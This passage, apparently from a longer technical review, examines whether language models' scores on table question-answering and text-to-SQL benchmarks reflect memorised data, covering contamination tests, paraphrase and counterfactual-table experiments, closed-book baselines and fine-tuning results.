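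The comparison only works if the two tests are equally hard. Ranaldi and colleagues matched the average number of tables and columns and used the same rules to grade difficulty. They also had ten people pick the correct query for a question from three options. Participants averaged 91% on Spider and 94% on Termite. This suggests Termite isn't harder for people, although recognising a correct query is easier than writing one.

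Their first experiment tested whether GPT-3.5 had memorized Spider's schemas. They hid a quarter of the column names in each database and asked the model to fill them in. A model can predict some names from the rest of the schema, but this should work about equally well for Spider and Termite. GPT-3.5 recovered 33.42% of the names in Spider and 13.21% in Termite. It recovered every name in two Spider databases, but at most 44.44% in any Termite database.

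They then asked GPT-3.5 to write the queries, first with the full description of each database and then with a reduced one. The reduced description omits the declared links between tables, so the model has to work out from the column names which columns to join. It also omits the sample rows, because matching values in two tables could reveal the links. Ranaldi and colleagues call this *adversarial table disconnection*. They reasoned that a model that remembered the database could write the queries without the missing information.

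| Difficulty | Spider, full | Spider, reduced | Termite, full | Termite, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.11% | 91.08% | 74.00% | 62.00% |
| Medium | 77.21% | 72.71% | 67.06% | 63.70% |
| Hard | 48.83% | 48.71% | 28.33% | 22.67% |
| Extra hard | 30.94% | 28.96% | 31.14% | 28.98% |

With full descriptions, GPT-3.5 scored 16 points higher on Spider's easy questions than on Termite's, and about 20 points higher on the hard ones. Together with the recovered column names, this is good evidence that familiarity raised its Spider scores. But its scores on the extra-hard questions were almost equal. Perhaps the model had memorised fewer of those long queries, or the tests differ in some way that the matching did not control for.

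The evidence from the reduced descriptions is weaker. On hard questions, accuracy fell by 5.66 points on Termite and hardly at all on Spider, as Ranaldi and colleagues expected. But Termite has only about 50 questions at each level, so its drop amounts to about three questions. On medium questions, accuracy fell slightly more on Spider.

The largest drop, 12 points, was on Termite's easy questions. Easy questions use only one table, so removing the links between tables can't explain it. The missing sample rows are a more likely cause, since a model without them has to guess how the values are written. GPT-3.5 may have needed the rows less on Spider, either because it had memorized the format of the values or because Spider's questions use the same wording as the data.

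GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, so the exact scores matter less than the method. Ranaldi and colleagues also report signs of contamination in GPT-4 in small pilot experiments.

### Asking the same question in other words

Building a new test takes a lot of work, and a model's maker may eventually include it in the training data. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead rephrases the questions in existing tests. If a model has memorised a question and its query, its accuracy should fall as the wording moves further from the original.

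They used four tests of different ages: Spider (2018), SParC and CoSQL (both 2019) and BIRD (2023). OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question from the correct query and the schema. A program then drew the grammatical structure of the question and each paraphrase as trees and counted how many words it had to add, remove or replace to turn one tree into the other. The paraphrases ranked from 1 (fewest changes) to 10 (most). A second program filtered out paraphrases whose meaning seemed too different.

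Six models wrote queries for the original questions and the paraphrases. Accuracy on Spider fell from the first rank, and by ranks 8 to 10 every model had lost more than 10 points. Accuracy on SParC and CoSQL was stable or slightly better for the first few ranks and then fell. Accuracy on BIRD hardly changed.

To measure how steadily accuracy fell, Safarzadeh and colleagues used *Kendall's tau*:

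τ = (n_c − n_d) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of ranks, and the formula compares every possible pair of them. n_c is the number of pairs in which the more distant paraphrase has the better result, and n_d is the number in which it has the worse one. Ten ranks make 45 pairs. If the more distant paraphrase does worse in 43 pairs and better in 2, tau is −41/45, or about −0.91. The averages over the six models were:

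| Test | Release | Average tau, all ranks | Average tau, ranks 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 | −0.88 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 | −0.63 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 | −0.64 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

Tau measures how consistent a decline is, not how large. A model that lost a tenth of a point at every rank would have a tau of −1. So the size of the drop on Spider is also important evidence.

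The pattern fits contamination, because older tests have had more time to spread across the web. Safarzadeh and colleagues also checked other explanations. The distant paraphrases weren't noticeably longer, and accuracy still declined among paraphrases that shared a similar proportion of words with the original. For 100 Spider questions, people judged over 85% of the paraphrases equivalent to the original, with no clear difference between ranks. Changes in meaning may therefore have lowered accuracy overall, but they probably didn't cause the steady decline.

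Another check used Meta's LLaMA-4 Maverick to write the Spider paraphrases, in case GPT-5's style had caused the decline. Accuracy still fell, but by only 6 to 8 points at rank 10 in the three models tested. So the decline isn't specific to GPT-5's paraphrases, though its size may depend on which model writes them.

One of the failures they describe suggests a cause other than memorisation. A Spider question asks for "all distinct countries" of singers above a certain age, and the correct query uses the SQL keyword DISTINCT to remove duplicates. When the paraphrase asked for the "unique countries" instead, the model left the keyword out. The word "distinct" is a strong hint to use the keyword, and a model could benefit from it without having seen the question before. If Spider's questions generally follow the SQL more closely than BIRD's do, rephrasing would reduce accuracy more on Spider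 even if the model had memorised neither benchmark.

Safarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the tests differ in difficulty and style as well as age, so the trend doesn't prove that contamination caused the decline. Annotation errors in BIRD complicate the comparison further. ddkang reports in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* that these errors are widespread. If a reference query is wrong, a model that writes a correct one may be marked wrong on the original question and on every paraphrase, which makes its accuracy look more stable than it is.

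### What editing values can detect in a query

Editing the values can expose a query that contains a remembered fact, such as the one that selects Kenya directly, provided the edit changes that fact. It can also expose a query that gives the right answer by luck. Ranaldi and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 with *test suite accuracy*, which uses this idea. It runs the model's query and the correct one on up to 1,000 databases filled with random values, and counts the model's query as correct only if the results always agree. A query that omits a condition may pass on one database, but it is unlikely to pass on all of them.

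Editing the values can't reveal whether the model worked out a correct query or remembered it, because the query is the same text either way and returns the same results from any database. A model could have memorised all of Spider and still have a counterfactual gap of zero. The low SQL gaps on TempTabQA-C therefore don't show whether the models had seen similar queries in training.

To find memorised queries, researchers have to change the question or schema that the model sees. *LuthorSQL* (2026) describes a test that renames every table and column in eight databases and rewrites the correct queries to match. A program then checks that each rewritten query still returns the original result. This is the counterpart of a counterfactual table, but it changes the names and leaves the values alone. The paper also includes a kind of closed-book baseline, in which a model has to write the query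 from only the question and the database's name.

The paper also cut questions in half and had a model complete them. Naming the dataset in the prompt increased the overlap between the completions and the real questions by 0.11 to 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1, across the four datasets tested. This suggests that the model had seen the questions before.

A drop in accuracy after a schema change could still have more than one cause. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) organised the same data in several logically equivalent ways and found that models wrote substantially different queries and gave different answers. The models may have memorised certain schemas, or some layouts may be harder to understand.

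Remembering queries isn't necessarily a fault, either. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) generated over 20,000 questions and queries for 376 schemas and found that a few hundred templates covered the vast majority of them. A model that knows those templates and fills them in correctly does what its users want, even with data it has never seen.

The danger is that a model will use a familiar query pattern that doesn't fit the task. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) cites an experiment by Bodensohn and colleagues in which models had documentation for SIGNAL, a less common query language, but still leaned towards ordinary SQL. This resembles an intrusion error, except that the model recalls a way of writing queries instead of a fact, so changing the values in the tables would not reveal it.

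## How much of the fall can memory explain?

Control experiments can narrow down how much of the counterfactual gap comes from memory, which the size of the gap alone doesn't show. The simplest is the closed-book baseline, in which the model answers the questions without the table.

### An upper limit on recall

Memory can widen the accuracy gap between original and edited tables by supplying right answers for the originals or wrong ones for the edited versions. Either way, the model has to know the original answer.

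This limits what recall can do. Suppose a test has N questions and the model knows the original answers to K of them. A single question can add at most 1/N to the gap, which happens when the model is right before the edit and wrong after it. Recall can therefore add at most

m = K / N

where m is the share of questions whose original answers the model knows. For example, if a model knows 20 of 200 answers and its gap is 15 points, recall accounts for at most 10 of those points.

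The true figure may be much lower, because a model that can recall a fact can still read the table. The limit is useful mainly when m is small, since it rules out nothing if the model can recall every answer and m is 100%.

The closed-book baseline gives a rough value for m. Lucky guesses make it too high, and a prompt that fails to bring out what the model knows makes it too low. The limit accounts only for memory of whole answers. In a question with a join, remembering a player's citizenship can cause a model to answer wrongly even if it couldn't have recalled the final answer.

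### Twelve models on Wikipedia tables

Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, ran the controls that this calculation needs. They used WikiTableQuestions, Pasupat and Liang's set of questions about Wikipedia tables. One of the tables lists an athlete's competitions, and the question is "What was the first venue for the Asian Games?" The correct answer is "Bangkok, Thailand". The researchers replaced this value with Beijing or with the string "r@nD0m v@1u3", deleted it, or removed the whole table.

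These are the average exact-match scores of six large models (over 40 billion parameters) and six small ones (under 10 billion):

| Version | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| False value of the same type | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Random string | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Answer deleted | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| No table | 0.06 | 0.02 |

False values lowered the large models' score by 15 points, but these models answered only 6% of the questions when they had no table. By the formula above, recall explains at most 6 of the 15 points. For the small models, it explains at most 2 of 11 points. So recall seems too rare to account for most of the fall.

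Some other results show how fragile these models were. The large models' score fell from 0.36 to 0.24 when the researchers swapped the table's rows and columns and then shuffled the columns, even though no fact had changed and memory still agreed with the table. The random string also lowered the score by 7 points more than a plausible false value did, although a model only had to copy it.

Bhandari and colleagues also report that 40% of the large models' answers changed between right and wrong when the tables held false values, and they calculate a net fall of 14 points. These numbers imply that about 27% of answers went from right to wrong and 13% from wrong to right. Memory of the true facts can't explain the changes from wrong to right. The scoring may explain some of them, because all the false values were single words. For example, a model that gives only the city fails an exact match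 when the true value is "Bangkok, Thailand" but passes when the false value is "Beijing".

### How firm is the limit?

The calculation uses average scores, so an individual model could recall more than 6% of the answers, and recall could explain its whole gap. It also uses models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones can probably recall more.

The two tests also don't cover exactly the same questions. Bhandari and colleagues removed the table for 204 questions but edited values for only 141, because a cell can be edited only if it contains the answer. Even if every question the large models answered without a table was among those 141, their closed-book score on that group would be about 9% instead of 6%, which would still be less than the fall.

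Some of the edits were probably faulty, because GPT-3.5 wrote the false answers from a prompt that contained the question but not the table. If the question asks for the highest attendance and the replacement is a lower number, another row may now hold the correct answer. A model that reads the table properly would then be marked wrong. Errors like this add to the fall even when the model isn't relying on memory.

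The most serious problem is that a closed-book prompt may not bring out facts that a model has memorized. Without the table, New Delhi is a sensible answer to the question about the Asian Games, because it hosted the first ones in 1951. Only the table shows that the question is about one athlete's career. A model given a row for the 1998 Asian Games might well recall that they took place in Bangkok.

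The version with the answer deleted is therefore a better baseline. It keeps the year and the event, and it covers the same 141 questions as the version with false values. The large models scored 0.07 on it, which raises the limit on what memory could explain to about half of the fall. That limit is probably still too high, because the models may have worked out some of those answers from other cells rather than recalled them.

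Memory could explain much more of the fall in other tests. Without a table, GPT-4o answered about a quarter of Kulkarni and colleagues' original questions about athletes, so recall could in principle explain its whole gap of about 14 points with fixed examples. The two results don't conflict, because GPT-4o could answer far more of its questions from memory or by guessing.

### Editing a value without changing the answer

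The previous sections suggested controlling for strange inputs with questions whose answers stay the same after the edit. *FREB-TQA* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2024) includes such a control for questions that require counting, comparing or calculating. Annotators found the cells that each question depends on and cut the table down to them. They then edited one or two values to change the answer and, separately, edited one or two values in a way that left it the same.

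One question is who received the fewest votes. Olsson has 4 and Leslie has 15, so the answer is Olsson. Raising Olsson's total to 361 changes the answer to Leslie. Raising Leslie's total to 1,500 instead adds an unusual number to the table but doesn't change the answer. As a check, two people who had not made the edits answered 200 questions from the edited tables and got 92.5% and 93.5% right. Most of their mistakes were missing minus signs.

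For each kind of edit, Zhou and colleagues report the share of answers that changed between right and wrong, in either direction. These are the results on WikiTableQuestions for four of the systems they tested:

| System | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23.20% | 8.78% |
| Llama 2, trained further on table questions | 32.45% | 6.31% |
| TAPEX, a model built for table questions | 30.00% | 5.65% |
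| Binder, in which GPT-3.5 writes a query and a program runs it | 14.56% | 7.96% |

Edits that changed the answer lowered accuracy much more than edits that did not. If unusual values were the main problem, both kinds of edit should have lowered it by similar amounts. This counts against the simplest version of the sceptics' view, in which unusual values alone lower accuracy.

Memory did not necessarily cause the difference. An edit that changes the answer also creates a partly new problem, and a model that solves about half of such problems will sometimes solve one version and fail the other. GPT-3.5 scored 51.70% on the shortened tables, so on two unrelated questions of that difficulty, it would get exactly one right about half the time.

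The financial questions in the test are a better guide to the role of memory, because models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. GPT-3.5 got none of them right without the table. Yet when an edit changed the correct answer, 26.82% of its answers switched between right and wrong, slightly more than on the Wikipedia tables. When GPT-3.5 wrote queries instead, only 9.50% switched. GPT-3.5 probably made mistakes in arithmetic and comparison that running the queries avoided. An edit can therefore cause many of a model's answers to switch even when the model has nothing to recall.

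A shortcut based on position could also make a model repeat an old answer. Many tables list results in order, so a model can often find the lowest total by choosing the last row. If Olsson is in the last row, a model that does this answers Olsson before and after the edit, even if it has memorized nothing about the vote. When Zhou and colleagues moved the relevant rows, all six systems were less stable on questions that required a comparison than on other questions. The difference was 6.94 points for TAPAS but only 0.22 for GPT-3.5, so this shortcut probably mattered little for GPT-3.5.

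### Taking the table away

Zhou and colleagues also removed the tables. On the Wikipedia questions, the six systems scored between 35.92% and 58.12% with the original tables and between 2.80% and 8.84% without them. These results agree with Bhandari and colleagues' baseline, although the systems and questions differ.

They also tried removing only the cells needed to answer the question, and GPT-3.5 scored 16.52%, compared with 6.95% when the whole table was missing. The remaining cells may have helped it recall the facts, or it may have worked out the answer from them. The edits may also have left some of the evidence in place. Language models had picked the relevant cells, and three people who checked a sample agreed only moderately on whether the removals made the questions unanswerable. The closed-book score of 6.95% could understate the limit on recall by more than half.

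A right answer without the evidence doesn't prove that the model remembered the fact. After the relevant information had been removed, TAPEX and a similar model, OmniTab, still answered a few of the financial questions correctly. The answer to every one was "2019", which the models had evidently learned was a good guess during their further training.

Pang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables*, ran a similar check on their own test, TabIS. Each question offers a true and a false description of part of a table, so guessing gives 50%. For instance, one table lists an Audi engine with 265 kilowatts of power, and the false description credits it with the 309 kilowatts of another engine. The researchers removed the tables from 500 questions based on Wikipedia and 500 based on statistical reports:

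| Model | Wikipedia, table | Wikipedia, no table | Reports, table | Reports, no table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 53.6% | 52.2% | 47.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 63.3% | 56.0% | 53.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 70.0% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 48.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.1% | 56.8% | 68.3% | 52.4% |

With 500 questions, guessing would usually score between about 46% and 54%. All four scores on the reports without tables fall in that range. On Wikipedia, three of the four are slightly above it.

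A score near 50% can still hide some knowledge. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/2

so k = 2a − 1. GPT-3.5's 56.8% corresponds to knowing about 14% of the answers. With the table, its 75.1% corresponds to about 50%. Memory could have helped with some of the Wikipedia questions, but most of GPT-3.5's advantage over guessing depended on having the table. The test contains no altered tables, so it can't show what the model would do if the two disagreed.

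### Sorting the wrong answers

To estimate how much recall actually contributes to the gap, researchers can look at which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose the rotation of capitals from the earlier section covers ten countries. With the original table, a model gets nine of ten capitals right and misses only Chad's. These are its other answers:

| Country | Real capital | Capital in edited table | Answer without a table | Answer with edited table |
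|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | N'Djamena | Paris | N'Djamena |
| Japan | Tokyo | Paris | Tokyo | Paris |
| Kenya | Nairobi | Tokyo | Nairobi | **Nairobi** |
| Peru | Lima | Nairobi | Lima | **Lima** |
| Norway | Oslo | Lima | Oslo | Lima |
| Ghana | Accra | Oslo | Kumasi | **Accra** |
| Egypt | Cairo | Accra | Cairo | Accra |
| Cuba | Havana | Cairo | Havana | Cairo |
| Nepal | Kathmandu | Havana | Kathmandu | **Cairo** |
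| Chad | N'Djamena | Kathmandu | Abéché | **Havana** |

The five answers the model gets wrong with the edited table are in bold. It also got Chad wrong with the original table, so the gap is 40 points instead of 50. Without a table, it named eight of the capitals correctly, so recall could explain a fall of at most 80 points. That limit is larger than the gap, so it doesn't rule out recall as the cause of the whole fall.

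The answers for Kenya, Peru and Ghana are intrusion errors, since they match the real capitals. Recall is plausible for Kenya and Peru, whose capitals the model also named without a table. It is less plausible for Ghana, because without a table the model answered Kumasi. The edit had moved Accra to the row below Ghana's, so the model probably read the wrong row. It seems to have made a similar mistake with Nepal, answering Cairo, which is in the row above. If so, recall explains about 20 of the 40 points. The memorisation ratio would be less informative, since it counts Ghana as recall and leaves out Nepal.

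Even the 20 points are uncertain because of how the table was edited. Rotating the capitals by one row always puts the old capital in the row just below its country, so a model that reads one row too low gives the same answer as one that relies on memory. Moving each capital several rows would make this overlap less likely, and leaving the old capital out of the rows the model sees would prevent it.

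Counting intrusion errors can also miss some of memory's influence. If the model had trouble finding Nepal's row, it may have answered Kathmandu from memory with the original table, then misread the edited table and answered Cairo. Memory would have raised the original score and widened the gap, but the count would miss this error because Cairo is not Nepal's real capital. The count also leaves out joins in which the model remembered only one of the facts.

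Wang and Liu plan to add two controls to ContraTable in future work. They will ask the questions without the tables, and check whether errors involve edited values and whether the wrong answers match the original database. Without these controls, their present results can't show how much of the gap comes from recall.

In some cases, the closed-book baseline could quickly show that recall of whole answers explains only part of the fall. At Level 2, Qwen3.5-9B answered 16 fewer of the 79 questions correctly after the edits. If it knew only five of the original answers without the tables, recall of whole answers could explain at most five of those 16. It is hard to predict how many answers the model knows because ContraTable edits both familiar facts, such as capitals, and obscure ones, such as a player's height or preferred foot.

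### Tables that models have seen before

Supporters of the memory view can also cite direct evidence that models memorise public tables. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten datasets. They distinguish memorising a dataset's rows from learning its statistical patterns and from knowing facts about it, such as its column names.

One of their tests gives the model the first few rows of a file and asks for the next ones. Both models passed it on all seven datasets that anyone can download without signing an agreement. A 2024 follow-up with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget*, includes an example that uses census data on incomes. The prompt breaks off in the middle of someone's occupation, and the model finishes the word, completes the row and continues with the next.

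A model can memorise the start of a file without memorising the rest. GPT-4 could continue from random places in only four of the seven datasets. Bordt and colleagues suggest that this is because programmers often publish notebooks that print only a file's first rows. GPT-3.5 had still learned the general patterns of the census data, and none of the new rows it generated was an exact copy of a real one.

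Memorisation can greatly raise a score. With 20 examples in the prompt, GPT-4 predicted who survived the *Titanic* with 98% accuracy, while a standard statistical method trained on the data reached 84%. On Spaceship Titanic, a fictional dataset from 2022 that the models had probably not seen, GPT-4 scored 69% and the standard method 80%. But in these prediction tasks the prompt leaves out the answer, so the model can't read it from a table.

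A model may know a dataset without being able to repeat its rows word for word. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) therefore used multiple-choice questions in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*. Models had to pick the missing values in a row from five options, or pick the one real row among four fakes. The researchers also asked these questions about altered versions of each dataset. One version replaced every value with a different one from the same column, much like a counterfactual table, and another replaced the column names and categories with codes.

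Four of eight public datasets showed signs of contamination. On the *Titanic* data, swapping the values or using codes lowered accuracy substantially, which suggests that the models depended on the familiar names and values. Accuracy stayed relatively high after each column was shuffled separately, so part of the models' advantage came from knowing which values were common.

Silvestri and colleagues count a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing on the real data. This is a low bar, because a model might guess a passenger's fare from the ticket class without having seen that passenger's row. The label alone doesn't separate such guesses from recall, though comparisons with altered versions of the data and with simple statistical methods help. The researchers also acknowledge that they measure whether a model knows a dataset, not how much this knowledge raises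 its scores.

Contamination also depends on the model. In Bordt and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 could recite rows from a well-known diabetes dataset, but Silvestri and colleagues found no sign that six open models were contaminated with it. The results could differ because of the models' training or the tests. A negative result also doesn't prove that a model never saw the data.

### Why exposure doesn't prove recall

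The clearest evidence of exposure comes from searching the training data, which is possible only when a developer releases it. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) did this for Tabula-8B, a model trained on about 4 million tables to predict missing values. They searched for examples from the datasets on which it scored highest. All 753 rows of a test on women's employment were in the training data, including the answers, so the model's 99.6% accuracy on that test isn't evidence that it generalises.

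Other cases are harder to interpret. One test asks which of four ranges Bitcoin's closing price falls in. The training data contained test examples with their answers, in up to four places each. But the prompt also includes the adjusted closing price, which is usually almost the same number, so a model could score close to 100% either by remembering the closing price or by using the adjusted one.

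A model can also benefit from memory without having seen the test. In another task, it is given a date on which someone exercised and has to name the day of the week. Gorla and Puduppully found none of the exercise records in the training data, but they found 844 records in unrelated tables that paired one of the dates, 30 November 2021, with Tuesday. Searching for copies of the test would not have revealed this. The model's accuracy of 99.4% doesn't show whether it remembered the pairing or worked out the day.

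A model that can recall the facts may still answer from the table. GPT-5.4-Mini can presumably recall the capitals of most countries, yet it made no mistakes on ContraTable's edited tables at Level 1. A model may also be unable to recall a table it was trained on. The twelve models that Bhandari and colleagues tested had probably been trained on many of the Wikipedia tables, but could answer few of the questions when the tables were withheld.

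## Does the gap shrink with stronger models or with training?

Researchers have mostly tested old or small models on counterfactual tables. If stronger models have no counterfactual gap, the problem will disappear as people switch to them. Otherwise, developers will have to train models to follow the table, or have them write queries without access to the values.

### Overall scores on ContraTable

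These are ContraTable's results over all 214 question pairs, with the number of mistakes worked out from the published accuracies:

| Model | Original | Counterfactual | Gap | Mistakes, original | Mistakes, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 95.79% | 92.06% | 3.73 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 90.19% | 79.91% | 10.28 | 21 | 43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.11% | 72.43% | 11.68 | 34 | 59 |
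| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 82.24% | 70.09% | 12.15 | 38 | 64 |
| Gemma-4-E2B-it | 69.63% | 52.34% | 17.29 | 65 | 102 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.22% | 43.46% | 24.76 | 68 | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 61.21% | 43.46% | 17.75 | 83 | 121 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 42.52% | 32.24% | 10.28 | 123 | 145 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.64% | 20.56% | 6.08 | 157 | 170 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.14% | 0.93% | 4.21 | 203 | 212 |

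Among the seven models that scored above 60% on the original database, the gap falls as accuracy rises, except for Qwen3.5-2B. Lucky answers on the original questions probably don't explain this trend, because they would raise both a model's accuracy and its gap.

Wang and Liu conclude that stronger models narrow the gap but don't remove it. But the false facts roughly doubled the mistakes of the two best models, and increased those of the other five by 46–78%. So the best models have small gaps because they make few mistakes of any kind, and there is no sign that false facts affect them proportionally less. Gemini's figures are too small to be precise, but they are no evidence that it relies on the table more than weaker models do. Users of the best models would still get fewer wrong answers.

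The three weakest models have small gaps only because they have few correct answers to lose. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has a smaller gap than GPT-5.4-Mini, but it lost 23% of its correct answers (13 of 57), while GPT-5.4-Mini lost 11% (22 of 193).

The gap can therefore grow before it shrinks. Among the instruction-following Llama models, it rises from 6.08 points at 1 billion parameters to 10.28 at 3 billion and 24.76 at 8 billion. Testing only these three would suggest that larger models are worse at following tables.

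### Two sizes of Qwen and Gemma

Comparing models from the same family removes some of the differences in how developers trained them. Qwen3.5-9B had a net loss of 25 correct answers after the edits, compared with 38 for Qwen3.5-2B. It lost eight fewer at Level 1 and seven fewer at Level 2, but two more at Level 3. The larger Gemma model also lost fewer answers overall than the smaller one, but two more at Level 3.

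The larger models were better at finding cells and following joins in the altered database. On Level 3, the hardest questions, they were more accurate with both databases, so they had more correct answers to lose. The share they lost after the edit hardly differed by size, at 16% and 19% for the two Qwen models and 25% and 26% for the two Gemma models.

### Llama with and without instruction tuning

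*Instruction tuning* trains a model on requests paired with good responses. Llama-3.1-8B, which has only learned to continue text, scored 5.14% on the original database. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model after instruction tuning, scored 68.22%.

The untuned model's gap is about 20 points smaller, but that model could barely do the task, partly because the prompt gave it no worked examples. It answered 11 original questions correctly and only 2 counterfactual ones, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that tuning made the model depend more on memory. A fairer comparison would put several examples in the prompt for both models.

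*Context Is King* (2026) offers some evidence on what tuning adds. It gave models a new order for familiar sequences, such as the months, and examined their internal representations. Large models rearranged their representations to fit the new order even without instruction tuning, but smaller models needed tuning to do so.

The same experiments suggest that size helps. Gemma models with 12 and 31 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 27 billion always named the next item in the new order correctly, while less capable models gave the next item in the usual order. But when the answer was two or more steps away, accuracy fell unless the models reasoned step by step. Similarly, the better models in ContraTable could look up a false value but had more trouble combining it with other values.

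### What larger models do

Searches of research preprints found no counterfactual-table results for the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest is a small test in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026), which overwrote one or two cells in real tables and gave the tables to models labelled Sonnet and Opus, names Anthropic uses for its models. Some edits were extreme, such as cutting Italy's GDP to $50, and others were subtle, such as lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres, below Monte Rosa's 4,634.

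The test counts intrusion errors separately from other wrong answers, but its main comparison uses only 20 questions. A model with a 14% error rate would get all 20 right about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score couldn't rule out a gap like GPT-5.4-Mini's.

More results exist for prose. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted facts the models could recall. They kept only questions that every model could answer reliably without the document. On most test sets, the majority of answers followed the document. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave the recalled answer most often, while Google's Gemini behaved more like the two open models.

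Luo and colleagues count the real-world answer as correct, so this isn't a failure in their experiment. Their prompt also differs from ContraTable's, which restricts the model to the tables. But the result gives reason to doubt that more capable models will automatically follow whatever input they get.

*When Less is More* (2026) found that size can even make the problem worse. When Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 billion to 90 billion parameters were trained to compress passages into a much shorter internal form, the larger models were more likely to replace facts in the passage with facts they already knew. This result may not carry over to counterfactual tables, because compression discards details that the model then has to fill in, while a model answering a question about a table in its prompt can still look at every cell.

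### Do reasoning models do better?

*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine general models with three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Each question comes with two sources that disagree, a text and a *knowledge graph*, which is a collection of facts stored as triples. Either source alone is enough to answer some questions, but others require the model to combine them.

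The prompt warned the models that the sources might conflict. These are the exact-match scores, with averages calculated from the published results for each model:

| False source | Sources needed | General models, average | Reasoning models, average | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | one | 26.0% | 34.6% | 30.3% | 33.2% |
| Triples | both | 24.2% | 36.5% | 26.7% | 37.0% |
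| Text | one | 46.4% | 47.1% | 53.4% | 40.2% |
| Text | both | 40.3% | 44.1% | 51.9% | 39.3% |

The reasoning models did better on average, especially when the triples were false. But the general group includes several small models, which lowers its average. DeepSeek-V3.2 allows a closer comparison because it has versions with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved its score when the triples were false but lowered it by about 13 points when the text was false.

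Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models give more weight to detailed text. When asked to reason step by step, models often justified a false answer by pointing to the detail in the passage. In one example, GPT-4o was given a triple that correctly listed Richard Nixon's place of death as New York City and a passage that named Los Angeles. It chose Los Angeles because the passage seemed more reliable. A table cell is as terse as a triple, so a reasoning model might also distrust a cell if a longer text contradicted it.

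These results can't show that reasoning models are better at following false tables. The correct answers in this test are real facts, so a model could do well by ignoring both sources and answering from memory. Answering from memory would lower its score on a counterfactual table.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a prompt that makes the model list every candidate answer with an explanation before choosing one. On questions that either source alone could answer, the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 32.67% to 43.14% when the triples were false but lowered it from 46.57% to 41.90% when the text was false. This prompt too mainly changed which source the model trusted, rather than how well it judged them.

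### A few hundred altered examples

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a little extra training could fix RoBERTa's errors. If the model made these errors only because it hadn't been trained on altered examples, training it on a few hundred should raise its score on them without lowering its score on ordinary ones.

They first trained it further on examples with altered statements. With 100 examples, accuracy on altered statements with reversed verdicts rose from 51.48% to 57.91%, and more examples didn't help. But accuracy on the standard test fell from 74.88% to about 67%.

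Most of that loss probably came from undecided statements, which the standard test includes but the altered examples don't. On a sample of the original statements without undecided ones, accuracy fell only from 68.94% to 68.36% with 300 examples. The extra training may have taught the model to give the undecided verdict less often.

In a separate experiment, they trained the original model on counterfactual tables:

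| Extra examples | Standard test | Original tables, no undecided statements | Counterfactual, same verdict | Counterfactual, reversed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.88% | 71.99% | 69.65% | 44.01% |
| 100 | 69.72% | 66.05% | 75.03% | 50.40% |
| 200 | 69.88% | 65.86% | 75.03% | 50.57% |
| 300 | 67.34% | 65.59% | 74.23% | 52.09% |

With 300 examples, the gap between original tables and those with reversed verdicts shrank from 28 points to 13.5. Nearly half of that reduction came from worse performance on the original tables. Missing undecided statements can't explain this drop, because the comparison leaves them out.

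Training helped the model with new altered values of the kind it had trained on, but it still got only about half of the reversed verdicts right, which is no better than guessing between two options. Training also made the model worse at ordinary tables about unfamiliar topics, where accuracy fell from 64.94% to 57.58%.

In 2025, Yamin and colleagues found a similar problem in newer models, which are far stronger than RoBERTa. Simple fine-tuning often failed to teach these models to reason from false assumptions, and often damaged their stored factual knowledge.

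### Generating examples from altered tables

Hand-edited examples are expensive. *Generation of Training Examples for Tabular Natural Language Inference* (Bussotti, Veltri and colleagues, 2023) presents Tenet, a system that generates training examples from a table alone. It selects some cells, describes them with an SQL query, and has a language model turn the result into a statement. From a table in which Mike is 47 and Anne is 22, it might produce "Mike is older than Anne", which the table supports.

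To produce a false statement, Tenet copies the table and shuffles some of its columns, then adds or removes a row. In the altered copy, Mike is 18 and Anne is 19, so the system writes that Mike is younger than Anne. It then pairs this statement with the original table, which contradicts it. The training data therefore never includes the altered table, so the model learns to check statements against a table but isn't trained to accept tables that contradict common knowledge.

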